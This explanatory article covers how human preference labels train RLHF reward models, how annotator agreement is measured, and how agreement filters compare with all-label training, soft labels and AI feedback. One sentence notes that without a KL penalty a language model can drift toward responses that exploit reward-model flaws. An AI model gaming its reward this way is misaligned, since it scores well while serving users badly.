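# Training on Human Preference Labels That Annotators Agree On, Compared with Using All Labels and with AI Feedback

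## How preference labels train a model, and where disagreement enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its responses suit the people who use it. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. A separate model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any response, and the developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and the method has since become a standard part of training chat models.

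People who judge the same two responses often pick different ones. The MultiPref dataset contains about 10,000 response pairs, each judged by four annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators disagreed about the better response in about 39% of these pairs, excluding those where nobody had more than a slight preference. A developer can discard such cases, settle them by vote, train on the conflicting choices unchanged, or get the choices from a language model instead of from people, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Each option changes what the reward model learns.

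### One comparison, from annotator to trained model

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Response A is a 356-word numbered list of factors to consider, and Response B says in 53 words that it depends on the person. A *comparison* is one prompt with two candidate responses, shown to an annotator who picks the better one. The annotator's recorded choice is a *preference label*. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response need only be better than the other, and both may be wrong. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer a response on a graded scale, but developers usually reduce this to which response the annotator preferred before training.

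Developers usually collect comparisons after fine-tuning a model on human-written answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned the language model on contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. They then collected rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and used another 31,000 prompts, without human labels, for reinforcement learning. About 40 contractors wrote the answers and ranked the responses.

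To make a reward model, a developer takes a language model, removes the layer that predicts the next word and puts in a layer that outputs a single number. Nobody supplies the right number for any response, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives the two responses scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that an annotator prefers A is the logistic function, σ, of the difference:

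$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. Adding ten to both leaves the probability where it was. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

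Suppose that partway through training the long necklace answer (A) scores 1.2 and the short one (B) scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the reward model gives A a 69% chance of winning. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator chose B, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Each training step changes the reward model's parameters to lower the loss, which widens the gap after a label for A and narrows it after a label for B. The strength of the push on the gap equals the probability the reward model gave the other outcome, which is 0.31 after a label for A and 0.69 after a label for B. The unexpected label here therefore pushes the scores more than twice as strongly as the expected one, which matters when some labels are mistakes.

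Once the reward model is ready, the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the responses that scored well. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which remains common. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

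where x is a prompt, y a response, π the language model in training and π_ref the model it started from. The KL term measures how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from the old one, and τ sets the price of moving. Without that penalty the language model can drift towards responses that exploit flaws in the reward model, scoring well and reading badly. No annotator judges the responses during this stage. If the labels have taught the reward model that long answers beat short ones, that lesson now applies to every prompt in the set.

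Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular way to do this, applies the same logistic loss to the same labels but replaces the reward model's scores with the language model's own log-probabilities, measured relative to π_ref. Conflicting labels therefore still affect training.

### When four annotators split three to one

If four annotators judge the two necklace answers, and three choose A and one chooses B, the result is a *contested comparison*. This split is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, because a probability of 0.69 for A means that about three annotators in ten are expected to choose B. A split vote is evidence that the gap between the scores is modest. But the model uses one set of scores for everybody. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, that it assumes all annotators share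 the same underlying preferences. The same four labels could come from three annotators who strongly prefer detail and one who strongly prefers brevity, or from four who can hardly tell the answers apart.

The developer can drop the comparison. An *agreement filter* keeps a comparison only if its annotators agree to a set degree, and training on what passes is *agreed-only training*. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used such a filter. It collected three to five labels per comparison, kept the three closest in strength of preference, and excluded the comparison from reward-model training if those three were more than two points apart. This rule is looser than unanimity, because two annotators who slightly prefer opposite responses can still be close together on the scale. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the predecessor of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, also used a two-point threshold. It chose this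 as a compromise between the noise in the ratings and the amount of data retained, on the grounds that some of the differences came from taste and not from misreading the task.

If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences correctly, near-even comparisons provide the most information per label, so dropping them discards useful data. The information that one label carries about the scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that A wins. That product is 0.21 at p = 0.69 and under 0.05 at p = 0.95.

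Or the developer can take a vote and keep the *majority label*, A, as the only label. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the standard practice where several annotators have judged the same comparison. The three-to-one case then enters training looking exactly like a unanimous one. (With four annotators a vote can also tie, so the developer needs a rule for that.)

*All-label training* keeps the four labels as four training examples, three for A and one for B. The three raise the gap and the one lowers it, and these effects balance when the predicted probability of A is 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. With a majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so only the other comparisons or the end of training limit the gap.

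A *soft label* records the split itself, as a probability of 0.75 for A. The loss is then a weighted average of the two possible losses:

$$-0.75 \ln \sigma(0.8) - 0.25 \ln \sigma(-0.8) = 0.57$$

This is the total loss from the four separate labels divided by four, so it is lowest at the same gap. If every comparison has four labels, soft labels and all-label training have the same overall loss up to a constant factor. They differ when the number of labels varies, because all-label training counts a comparison with four labels four times as much as a comparison with one.

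Modern RLHF has used soft labels from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots from people's choices between short video clips. They stored each judgement as a distribution over the two clips, recorded a tie as half and half, and left out pairs that the person could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. This assumption keeps the predicted probability of either choice above 0.05, so the loss on a single stray label never exceeds about 3.0, however far apart the clips' scores are.

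The remaining option is to use an *AI labeller*, a language model that takes the prompt and both responses and outputs a choice between them. Lambert describes judging by language model as a response to the cost of human preference data. In plain RLAIF, the split among human annotators has no effect, and each comparison is used in training with the AI labeller's label.

At the current gap of 0.8, the choices compare as follows.

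| Choice | What enters the training data | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the comparison | Nothing | 0 | None |
| Keep the majority label | A | 0.37 | 0.31 wider |
| Keep all four labels | A, A, A, B | 2.28 in total | 0.24 wider in total |
| Record a soft label | 0.75 for A | 0.57 | 0.06 wider |
| Ask an AI labeller | A or B | 0.37 or 1.17 | 0.31 wider or 0.69 narrower |

Here the majority label widens the gap five times as strongly as the soft label does. At a gap of 2.0, the majority label still widens the gap, while the soft label narrows it. A similar difference appears in real training. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref both ways and tested them on comparisons where annotators largely agreed. The models gave the higher-scoring response an average probability of 0.79 after training on majority labels and 0.67 after training on all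 labels.

So far we have assumed that several people judged the comparison, but often only one did. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by a single contractor because of cost. In such *single-label training*, people still disagree about some comparisons, but the labels don't show it. If only one of the four necklace annotators had labelled the comparison, there would have been a one in four chance of recording B, and an agreement filter would have had no other labels to compare.

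### Agreement belongs to comparisons, not prompts

Annotators agree or disagree about a pair of responses, and one prompt can supply many pairs. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which gives six comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine. Developers sometimes speak of keeping the prompts that annotators agree on, but taken literally, that is a different rule from keeping the pairs they agree on.

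Suppose two annotators rank four necklace answers, one in the order A, B, C, D and the other B, A, C, D. They agree on five of the six pairwise comparisons. A filter that drops only disputed comparisons removes one, while a filter that drops every prompt with a disagreement removes all six, including those in which both annotators ranked D last. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If agreement on each comparison were independent, two annotators would agree on all six only about 15% of the time. Comparisons from one ranking are far from independent, so the true share is probably higher, but a prompt-level filter would still discard many comparisons that nobody disputed.

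When each prompt has only two responses, filtering prompts by agreement is the same as filtering comparisons by agreement. *HelpSteer2*, for example, has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. In such datasets, "keeping agreed prompts" can describe a filter on comparisons without causing confusion, and this is usually what the phrase means.

### What "accuracy" can mean

*Reward-model accuracy* is the share of comparisons held out from training on which the reward model gives the human-chosen response the higher score. This definition doesn't specify whose choice counts when annotators disagree.

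Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the labels of people in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labellers matched each other, which was about 73%. Disagreement between annotators keeps the highest possible accuracy against single labels well below 100%. If annotators split three to one on every comparison, a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a randomly chosen annotator 75% of the time, and no model could do better. Two randomly chosen annotators would match each other 62.5% of the time.

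The same reward model would have 100% accuracy if it were tested against majority labels, even though its reward scores would be unchanged. Removing contested comparisons from the test set has a similar effect, so a comparison of agreed-only with all-label training means little unless both reward models are tested on the same labels.

Developers ultimately care about the language model that training produces, and these percentages are only loosely linked to its quality. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy against an ideal "ground truth" reward. They proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model arbitrarily slowly, and more slowly than a reward model that gets nearly every pair wrong. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but learning speed depends on how far apart the scores are for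 the responses the language model is likely to write. If those scores are close together, the gradient is small and reinforcement learning improves the model slowly. The proof comparing the two reward models uses a simplified language model and exact gradients, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. This matters for contested comparisons because a majority label and a soft label can produce the same order of scores with very different gaps between them.

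Wrong scores differ in how much harm they do. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, showed that reinforcement learning can stall around mediocre responses that the language model already produces often. A reward model that wrongly gives those responses a low score can speed up progress towards better ones. Reward model accuracy weighted by the harm each error does usually predicted the final language model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

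Tests disagree on whether a more accurate reward model produces a better final model. On *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, low scores roughly predicted bad results from PPO, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good language models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different starting points or had trained on different kinds of prompts. In *ResponseRank* (2025), more accurate reward models generally produced better behaviour across three simulated robots and a driving task. The preferences there came from the tasks' true rewards, so there was no annotator disagreement. For chat models, a gain of a few points in reward-model accuracy from filtering labels is at best weak evidence that the final model will be better, and weaker still if the reward model is already decent.

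## How agreement between annotators is measured

Before dropping contested comparisons, a developer has to measure how much annotators disagree on each one. The simplest measure is *raw pairwise agreement*, the percentage of pairs of annotators judging the same comparison who chose the same response. The four annotators who split three to one over the necklace answers form six pairs. The three who chose A form three agreeing pairs, so raw agreement is 50%.

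*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead defines raw agreement as the share of comparisons on which all annotators agree. This share can be much lower than the agreement between pairs of annotators. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues recruited 16 experts to compare AI-written research reports, with three experts judging each of 5,651 comparisons. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, but all three agreed on only 57.8% of the comparisons.

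Raw agreement overstates how consistent annotators are, because two annotators who picked between two responses at random would still agree half the time. The other common measures correct for this chance agreement.

### Cohen's kappa, worked by hand

Suppose two annotators judge the same ten comparisons.

| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
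| First annotator | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | A | B |
| Second annotator | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B | A |

They agree on comparisons 1 to 8, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.8. Each annotator chose A five times and B five times. If they had chosen independently at those rates, both would have picked A in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of cases and both would have picked B in another 0.25, so the chance agreement, p_e, is 0.5. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

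$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.6$$

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Kappa is negative when annotators agree less often than chance predicts.

Now suppose the developer swaps the names of the two responses in comparisons 5 to 8, perhaps so that A always stands for the newer model's response. Both annotators' labels for the first eight comparisons are now A, and each annotator has chosen A nine times out of ten. Their preferences haven't changed, and raw agreement is still 80%. But chance agreement has risen to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.82) / 0.18, or −0.11.

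Kappa can be low even when annotators usually agree, if one answer is much more common than the others. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In the scenarios modelled in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect became noticeable once one category's prevalence passed about 60%. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports a real example, a yes-or-no question that annotators answered yes only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.411, although the published figures imply that two annotators gave the same answer about 88% of the time. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by uneven answers, was 0.846.

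In preference labels, "A" and "B" are only names, so the developer can keep chance agreement close to 50% by randomising which response comes first. Kappa is then roughly twice the raw agreement minus one. For example, the 71.4% agreement that Lv and colleagues found becomes 0.428, the kappa they report. In such datasets, kappa adds no information beyond raw agreement, but the conversion does help to interpret thresholds. The common threshold of 0.6 for acceptable agreement means that two annotators must choose the same response 80% of the time.

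### Graded choices and larger groups

Many annotation forms ask how much better one response is. Plain kappa treats every mismatch on such a scale alike, so "slightly better" against "much better" counts as fully as "much better" against "much worse". The quadratic-weighted form, which *TripleGrader* (2026) sets out for a grading platform, charges each mismatch the squared distance between the two grades:

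$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, E_{ij}}$$

Here O_ij is the share of items that the first annotator graded i and the second graded j, and E_ij is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator gave each grade.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* uses a scale that runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. If the penalty is the squared difference between those numbers, annotators at opposite ends get a penalty of 36, and annotators at −1 and 1 get a penalty of 4. Annotators at −1 and −3 also get a penalty of 4, even though both prefer the first response. Of these last two disagreements, only the one between −1 and 1 matters to a developer who trains only on which response won, but weighted kappa penalizes both equally.

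The choice of weights can also change how strong the agreement appears. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven items on a four-point scale. The same ratings gave a kappa of 0.53 unweighted, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. A kappa for graded labels is therefore hard to interpret unless the publication states the weighting.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. It starts with the agreement on each comparison separately. If n annotators judge comparison i, and n_A choose A and n_B choose B, the share of agreeing pairs is

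$$P_i = \frac{n_A(n_A - 1) + n_B(n_B - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Fleiss' kappa uses P_i, the share of annotator pairs that agree on comparison i. With four annotators, P_i is 1 for a 4–0 vote, 0.5 for 3–1 and 0.33 for 2–2. The average of P_i over all comparisons replaces the observed agreement p_o, and chance agreement is calculated from the overall shares of A and B labels in the dataset. Every comparison must have the same number of labels, but the annotators can differ between comparisons.

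Krippendorff's alpha drops that requirement. It copes with missing labels and works with graded scales as well as plain choices. It compares observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels at random, D_e:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

In the ten-comparison table, D_o is 0.2. The table has ten As and ten Bs, so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 10/19, or 0.526, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.526, or 0.62. This is slightly higher than Cohen's kappa of 0.6 because alpha's calculation draws the second label from the 19 that remain. The difference shrinks as the dataset grows.

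*HelpSteer2* reported quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa on the grounds that, with about 1,000 annotators, the same people rarely judged the same set of samples. Krippendorff's alpha would also have been suitable for such data.

### Published rates

Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60% to 75%, and most published figures for chat and summarisation fall in or near that range. In an early study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) asked people to compare summaries of Reddit posts and also judged comparisons themselves. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, where the same model had written both summaries, and on about 80% of the easiest, where one summary was a model's and the other was human-written. They agreed on about 95% after discussing comparisons together, but this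 figure is hard to interpret because discussion can expose a misreading or lead one person to defer to another.

In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Individual labellers also agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice among three labellers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time.

Agreement scores depend as much on how hard the comparisons are as on how careful the annotators are. Lv and colleagues screened out weak reports and kept the best two for each question, which removed the easy comparisons. Even among their experts, Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.503 on law and regulation to 0.348 on the arts. The annotation procedure also affects agreement. Quan split 200 pairs of responses into two groups and asked three annotators to judge the first group directly. For the second group, the annotators scored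 five qualities, such as logic and readability, before giving an overall preference. They agreed more on the overall preference in the second group.

Some studies have found lower agreement. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), people re-annotated existing preference pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, and the new labels matched the originals 59% of the time. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported 63% agreement with their own annotators.

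Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Diverging comparisons made up 39% of MultiPref and, by the same definition, 24% of HelpSteer2. However, the sharpest disagreements, in which annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, were more common in HelpSteer2 (15%) than in MultiPref (11%). The two datasets aren't fully comparable, because MultiPref's annotators compared the responses directly, while HelpSteer2's scored each response separately and Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the difference in scores.

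They also included the HelpSteer2 labels that the public release had removed, and removing labels can change kappa a lot. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected direct preferences for the HelpSteer2 responses. Weighted kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 once they kept only the three most similar labels per comparison and dropped the comparisons where even those were far apart, and to 0.878 once they dropped the comparisons whose average was near zero. The 0.890 reported in *HelpSteer3-Preference* was also calculated after filtering, so it greatly overstates how much annotators agree before any labels are removed.

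### Agreement of annotators with themselves

People also disagree with their own earlier choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people prefer chatbot responses that draw on memories of them. Ten participants came back after three days and repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of them (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first answered "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had answered "slightly better" (58.6%).

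The form also offered "about the same", and switching to that option counted as a mismatch, so some of the 24 mismatches may not be reversals. The difference between strong and slight preferences is plausible, but with so few comparisons it could easily be due to chance.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In 683 cases, one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in about 20% of those cases the ratings differed by 15 points or more. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These are ratings of single responses, so the results don't translate directly into agreement on comparisons between responses.

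Self-agreement is a useful baseline for agreement between people. If annotators shared the same preferences and differed only through random variation, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, one person's two answers would match no more often than two people's answers. Self-agreement well above agreement between people would point to lasting differences between them. Checking this requires both rates on the same comparisons, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that annotators for widely used RLHF datasets rarely judge the same output twice. The memory experiment can't be used to measure agreement between people, because each participant judged responses to their own queries.

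### From a statistic to a filter

The strictest common rule for filtering comparisons by agreement is unanimity, which keeps a comparison only if every annotator chose the same response. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used a similar rule in *Omni-Reward* to build a benchmark for reward models. Three annotators labelled each item, and the team discarded 15% of items for conflicting preferences. A vote threshold is looser and keeps a comparison if, say, four out of five annotators agree.

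Both rules depend heavily on how many people judge each comparison. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives an example from the summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues. Two summaries of a post about a road trip across the US received 11 votes each. Two votes drawn at random from those 22 would match 48% of the time, and in those cases the comparison would pass a unanimity filter. Five votes would all match only 3.5% of the time.

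The table shows the chance that a comparison passes, assuming that annotators choose independently.

| Share of people who would choose A | Two of two agree | Three of three agree | Five of five agree | At least four of five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 38% |
| 75% | 63% | 44% | 24% | 65% |
| 90% | 82% | 73% | 59% | 92% |

"Unanimous" therefore means something quite different with two labels per comparison than with five. The four-of-five rule keeps more of the clear comparisons and fewer of the evenly divided ones than two-annotator unanimity, but it needs two and a half times as many labels. Gooding and Mansoor addressed this by favouring comparisons with many votes when they picked their high-agreement training set.

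With graded labels, a developer can limit the spread of the ratings instead. Wang and colleagues, like *HelpSteer3-Preference*, dropped a comparison if its three closest labels spanned more than two points. In their example, the labels are −3, −1, 2 and 3, and the comparison is dropped because the closest three (−1, 2 and 3) span four points. If a fifth annotator had answered 2, the closest three would have been 2, 2 and 3, and the comparison would have passed even though two of the five annotators preferred the other response. Adding an annotator can therefore help a comparison pass this rule but never make it fail, which is the reverse of a unanimity rule. *HelpSteer2* added two annotators when the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, so the most disputed samples had the most chances to pass.

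A two-point limit on this scale still allows sets of labels such as −1, −1 and 1. Wang and colleagues removed these in a separate step because their average rounds to zero, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* also excludes them from reward-model training. Since −1 and 1 are the only opposite choices within two points of each other, the two steps together require the three closest labels to favor the same response.

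None of these rules works when each comparison has only one label, but a developer can still filter by how strongly the annotator preferred one response. The memory experiment did this by training and testing its reward model only on "much better" choices. Such a filter measures one person's confidence, and other people might confidently choose the other response.

A kappa for the whole dataset can't replace a rule applied to each comparison, because very different datasets can have the same kappa. For example, the 71.4% agreement that Lv and colleagues found could arise if, on every comparison, about 83% of experts would choose the same report. All comparisons would then be equally contested, and a filter would have no basis for separating them. The same agreement could also arise if experts always agree on 43% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 57%, which a filter could try to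 remove. With three labels per comparison, both datasets would have a kappa of 0.428 and unanimous votes on about 57% of comparisons.

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on their labels. That would be right for the evenly split dataset, but in the other dataset, a model that always chose the more popular report would match the majority label of three experts about 92% of the time. Collecting five labels per comparison would help distinguish the two datasets, because the votes would be unanimous on about 46% of comparisons in the evenly split dataset and 39% in the other.

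## The case for training only on comparisons annotators agree on

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists one pair of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of chatbot comparisons, as an example of an incorrect preference. The user asks how to study efficiently for a test. One response gives a paragraph of sensible advice, and the other reads "That's a tough one". The annotator chose the second response.

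Supporters of agreement filters worry about labels like this one. Suppose the reward model gives the advice a 95% chance of winning. A label for the advice widens the gap between their scores with a push of 0.05, while a label for the brush-off narrows it with a push of 0.95, as much as 19 labels for the advice. If one person in 20 really prefers the brush-off, these pushes cancel out and the estimate correctly stays near 95%. If the annotator clicked the wrong button, the reward model learns to score brush-offs too highly.

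Agreement is a cheap way to catch such labels. Annotators working independently rarely make the same mistake, so the developer doesn't need to know the right answer or pay an expert to supply it. Two more annotators would probably have chosen the study advice, and the comparison would then have failed a unanimity filter. *HelpSteer2* required at least three annotators per response, up from one in its predecessor, HelpSteer, on the grounds that noisy annotations could confuse the model about what earns a higher score.

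### Three annotators who are right 70% of the time

Call a label wrong if it names the response that most people would reject. Suppose three annotators judge a comparison independently, and each picks the better response with probability 0.7. A single label is then wrong 30% of the time. A majority label is wrong if all three annotators err or exactly two do:

$$0.3^3 + 3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 = 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216$$

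So voting cuts the error rate only from 30% to 21.6%. Keeping only the comparisons on which all three annotators agree cuts it to 7.3%. All three agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37, so the filter keeps 37% of comparisons. All three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so the share of kept comparisons with the wrong label is 0.027/0.37, or 7.3%.

| Chance that each annotator picks the better response | Single label wrong | Majority label wrong | Comparisons that pass unanimity | Wrong among those that pass |
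|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 2.8% | 73% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 21.6% | 37% | 7.3% |
| 0.5 | no better response | no better response | 25% | no better response |

The bottom row shows a weakness of the filter. When people are evenly divided, three annotators still agree by chance a quarter of the time, and the filter then keeps the comparison as if it were clear. If a dataset held equal numbers of all three kinds, the filter would keep 45% of it. Clear comparisons would rise from a third of the data to 54%, and evenly divided ones, whose labels are random, would fall from a third to 19%.

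The calculation also assumes that annotators err independently. If a confident falsehood fools all three, the filter passes it.

Filtering by agreement is cheap only if the developer already has several labels per comparison. Suppose a developer can buy 3,000 labels from annotators who are right 70% of the time. Labeling each comparison once gives 3,000 comparisons, 2,100 with the right label and 900 with the wrong one. Labeling each comparison three times and keeping only the unanimous ones gives 370 comparisons, 343 right and 27 wrong. Filtering is better only if the 873 extra wrong labels in the larger set would do more harm than its 1,757 extra right labels would do good.

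### How much harm wrong labels do

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the harm from label errors by adding them on purpose. They trained a large reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth, so they could corrupt any share of the labels. They then used direct preference optimisation to train a small language model (770 million parameters) on the corrupted labels, for summarising Reddit posts and for dialogue. They measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the new model's response above the starting model's.

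The damage grew faster as the labels got worse. Below a 30% error rate, ten more percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model beat its starting point more than half the time. The three-annotator example starts at a 30% error rate, the edge of the range where errors are relatively harmless, so filtering would help less there than on nearly random labels.

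Gao and colleagues also tested a filter that kept a pair only if the "true" reward model's confidence about which response was better reached a threshold. They calculated confidence from the score gap with the Bradley–Terry formula. In two of their three noise types, errors clustered on close comparisons, as they would if annotators mostly made mistakes when the responses were similar. For these two types, a threshold of 0.8 improved the win rate at every error rate and on both tasks, although it discarded more than half of the pairs. The third type flipped labels at random, regardless of how close the responses were, and the same threshold had no effect. A threshold of 0.99 made results worse for all three types, which Gao and colleagues attributed to the loss of data.

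Keeping only the labels that annotators agree on can remove random errors, which the confidence filter failed to do. That filter left the share of randomly flipped labels unchanged at every threshold, evidently because it responded to the size of the gap and not to whether the label matched it. An annotator's random slip doesn't change the gap, but it does break unanimity. In the arithmetic above, requiring three votes to agree cuts errors from 30% to 7.3%, wherever those errors fall.

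The success on close comparisons is also hard to transfer to practice, because the same reward model defined the right labels, supplied the filter's confidence and scored the results. Developers filtering real data don't have access to the right labels.

### Model confidence as a stand-in for human agreement

Datasets with only one label per comparison can't be filtered by annotator agreement, and collecting enough labels to measure agreement well would be expensive. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that estimating the share of people who prefer one response, within ten percentage points and with 95% confidence, takes 97 labels when people are evenly divided and 81 when they are split 70–30. They filtered by a reward model's confidence instead.

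Their theoretical argument treats the soft-label loss as the ideal, with p as the share of people who prefer the first response. A dataset with one label per pair uses only the loss for the labelled response. When the label names the more popular response, the two losses differ by (1 − p) times the reward gap, Δ. Lin and colleagues average the square of this difference over the dataset and write it as

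$$\text{MSE} = \big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (1 - \mathbb{E}[p])^2\big] \times \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$$

The first factor is small when p is high on average and varies little between pairs. Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should train on pairs with large and consistent differences.

The formula is weaker support than it looks, so the argument has to rest on the experiments. Splitting the average into two factors is valid only if p and the gap are unrelated, but Lin and colleagues estimate p from the gap. If the reward model's predictions are accurate, a pair with a gap of 0.2 contributes about 0.008 to the error. The contribution peaks at about 0.078 for a gap of 1.28 and falls beyond that. Close pairs contribute little because their two possible losses are almost equal, so dropping the closest ones can raise the average error.

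Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on all their HH-RLHF training pairs, ranked the pairs by the absolute difference between the scores it gave the two responses, and trained new reward models on the top 40% to 90%. They used random subsets of the same sizes as a control. To check the method, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. It picked the same response all 12 times on fewer than 40% of the pairs in the lowest fifth by score difference, and on more than half of those in the highest fifth. The difference is modest, and it measures GPT-4's consistency with itself, not agreement between people.

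The filtered reward models ranked held-out pairs about as accurately as the one trained on all the data, but the language models improved. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the human-chosen response in the test data.

| Language model and method | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, PPO | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs kept) |
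| Llama 2 7B, PPO | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% kept) |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% kept) |
| Llama 2 7B, direct preference optimisation | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% (60% kept) |

These are the best results from several subset sizes, while training on all pairs produced only one result. Random subsets also produced several results to choose from, so they are the fairer comparison, and the filter beat them by 6 to 11 points. For Mistral, the best random subset beat the full dataset by more than four points, which suggests how much luck and selecting the best result can add.

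The language model improved even though the reward model's accuracy didn't. The filtered reward models gave the human-chosen response a higher average probability, a measure Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy. They ranked responses about equally well, but with wider gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues found that close scores slow down reinforcement learning, which may explain the improvement. If so, the benefit comes from the wider gaps, and a developer might get some of it without discarding any data.

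This filter also can't catch the brush-off label, because it uses the absolute difference. If a reward model scores the study advice much higher than the brush-off, the difference is large, and the filter keeps the pair with its label unchanged. Wang, Zheng and colleagues kept the sign of the difference. They trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF data in different random orders and defined *preference strength* as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's, averaged across the models. The brush-off pair had a strength of −5.86. A pair about starting a running routine, in which both responses only ask what the user has in mind, had a strength of 0.003.

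About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength, which means that the ten models, on average, scored the rejected response above the chosen one despite having been trained on that label. GPT-4 usually disagreed with such labels too. Among validation pairs, it agreed with the human label on 16% of the 500 with the lowest strength, 54% of those near zero and 96% of the 500 with the highest.

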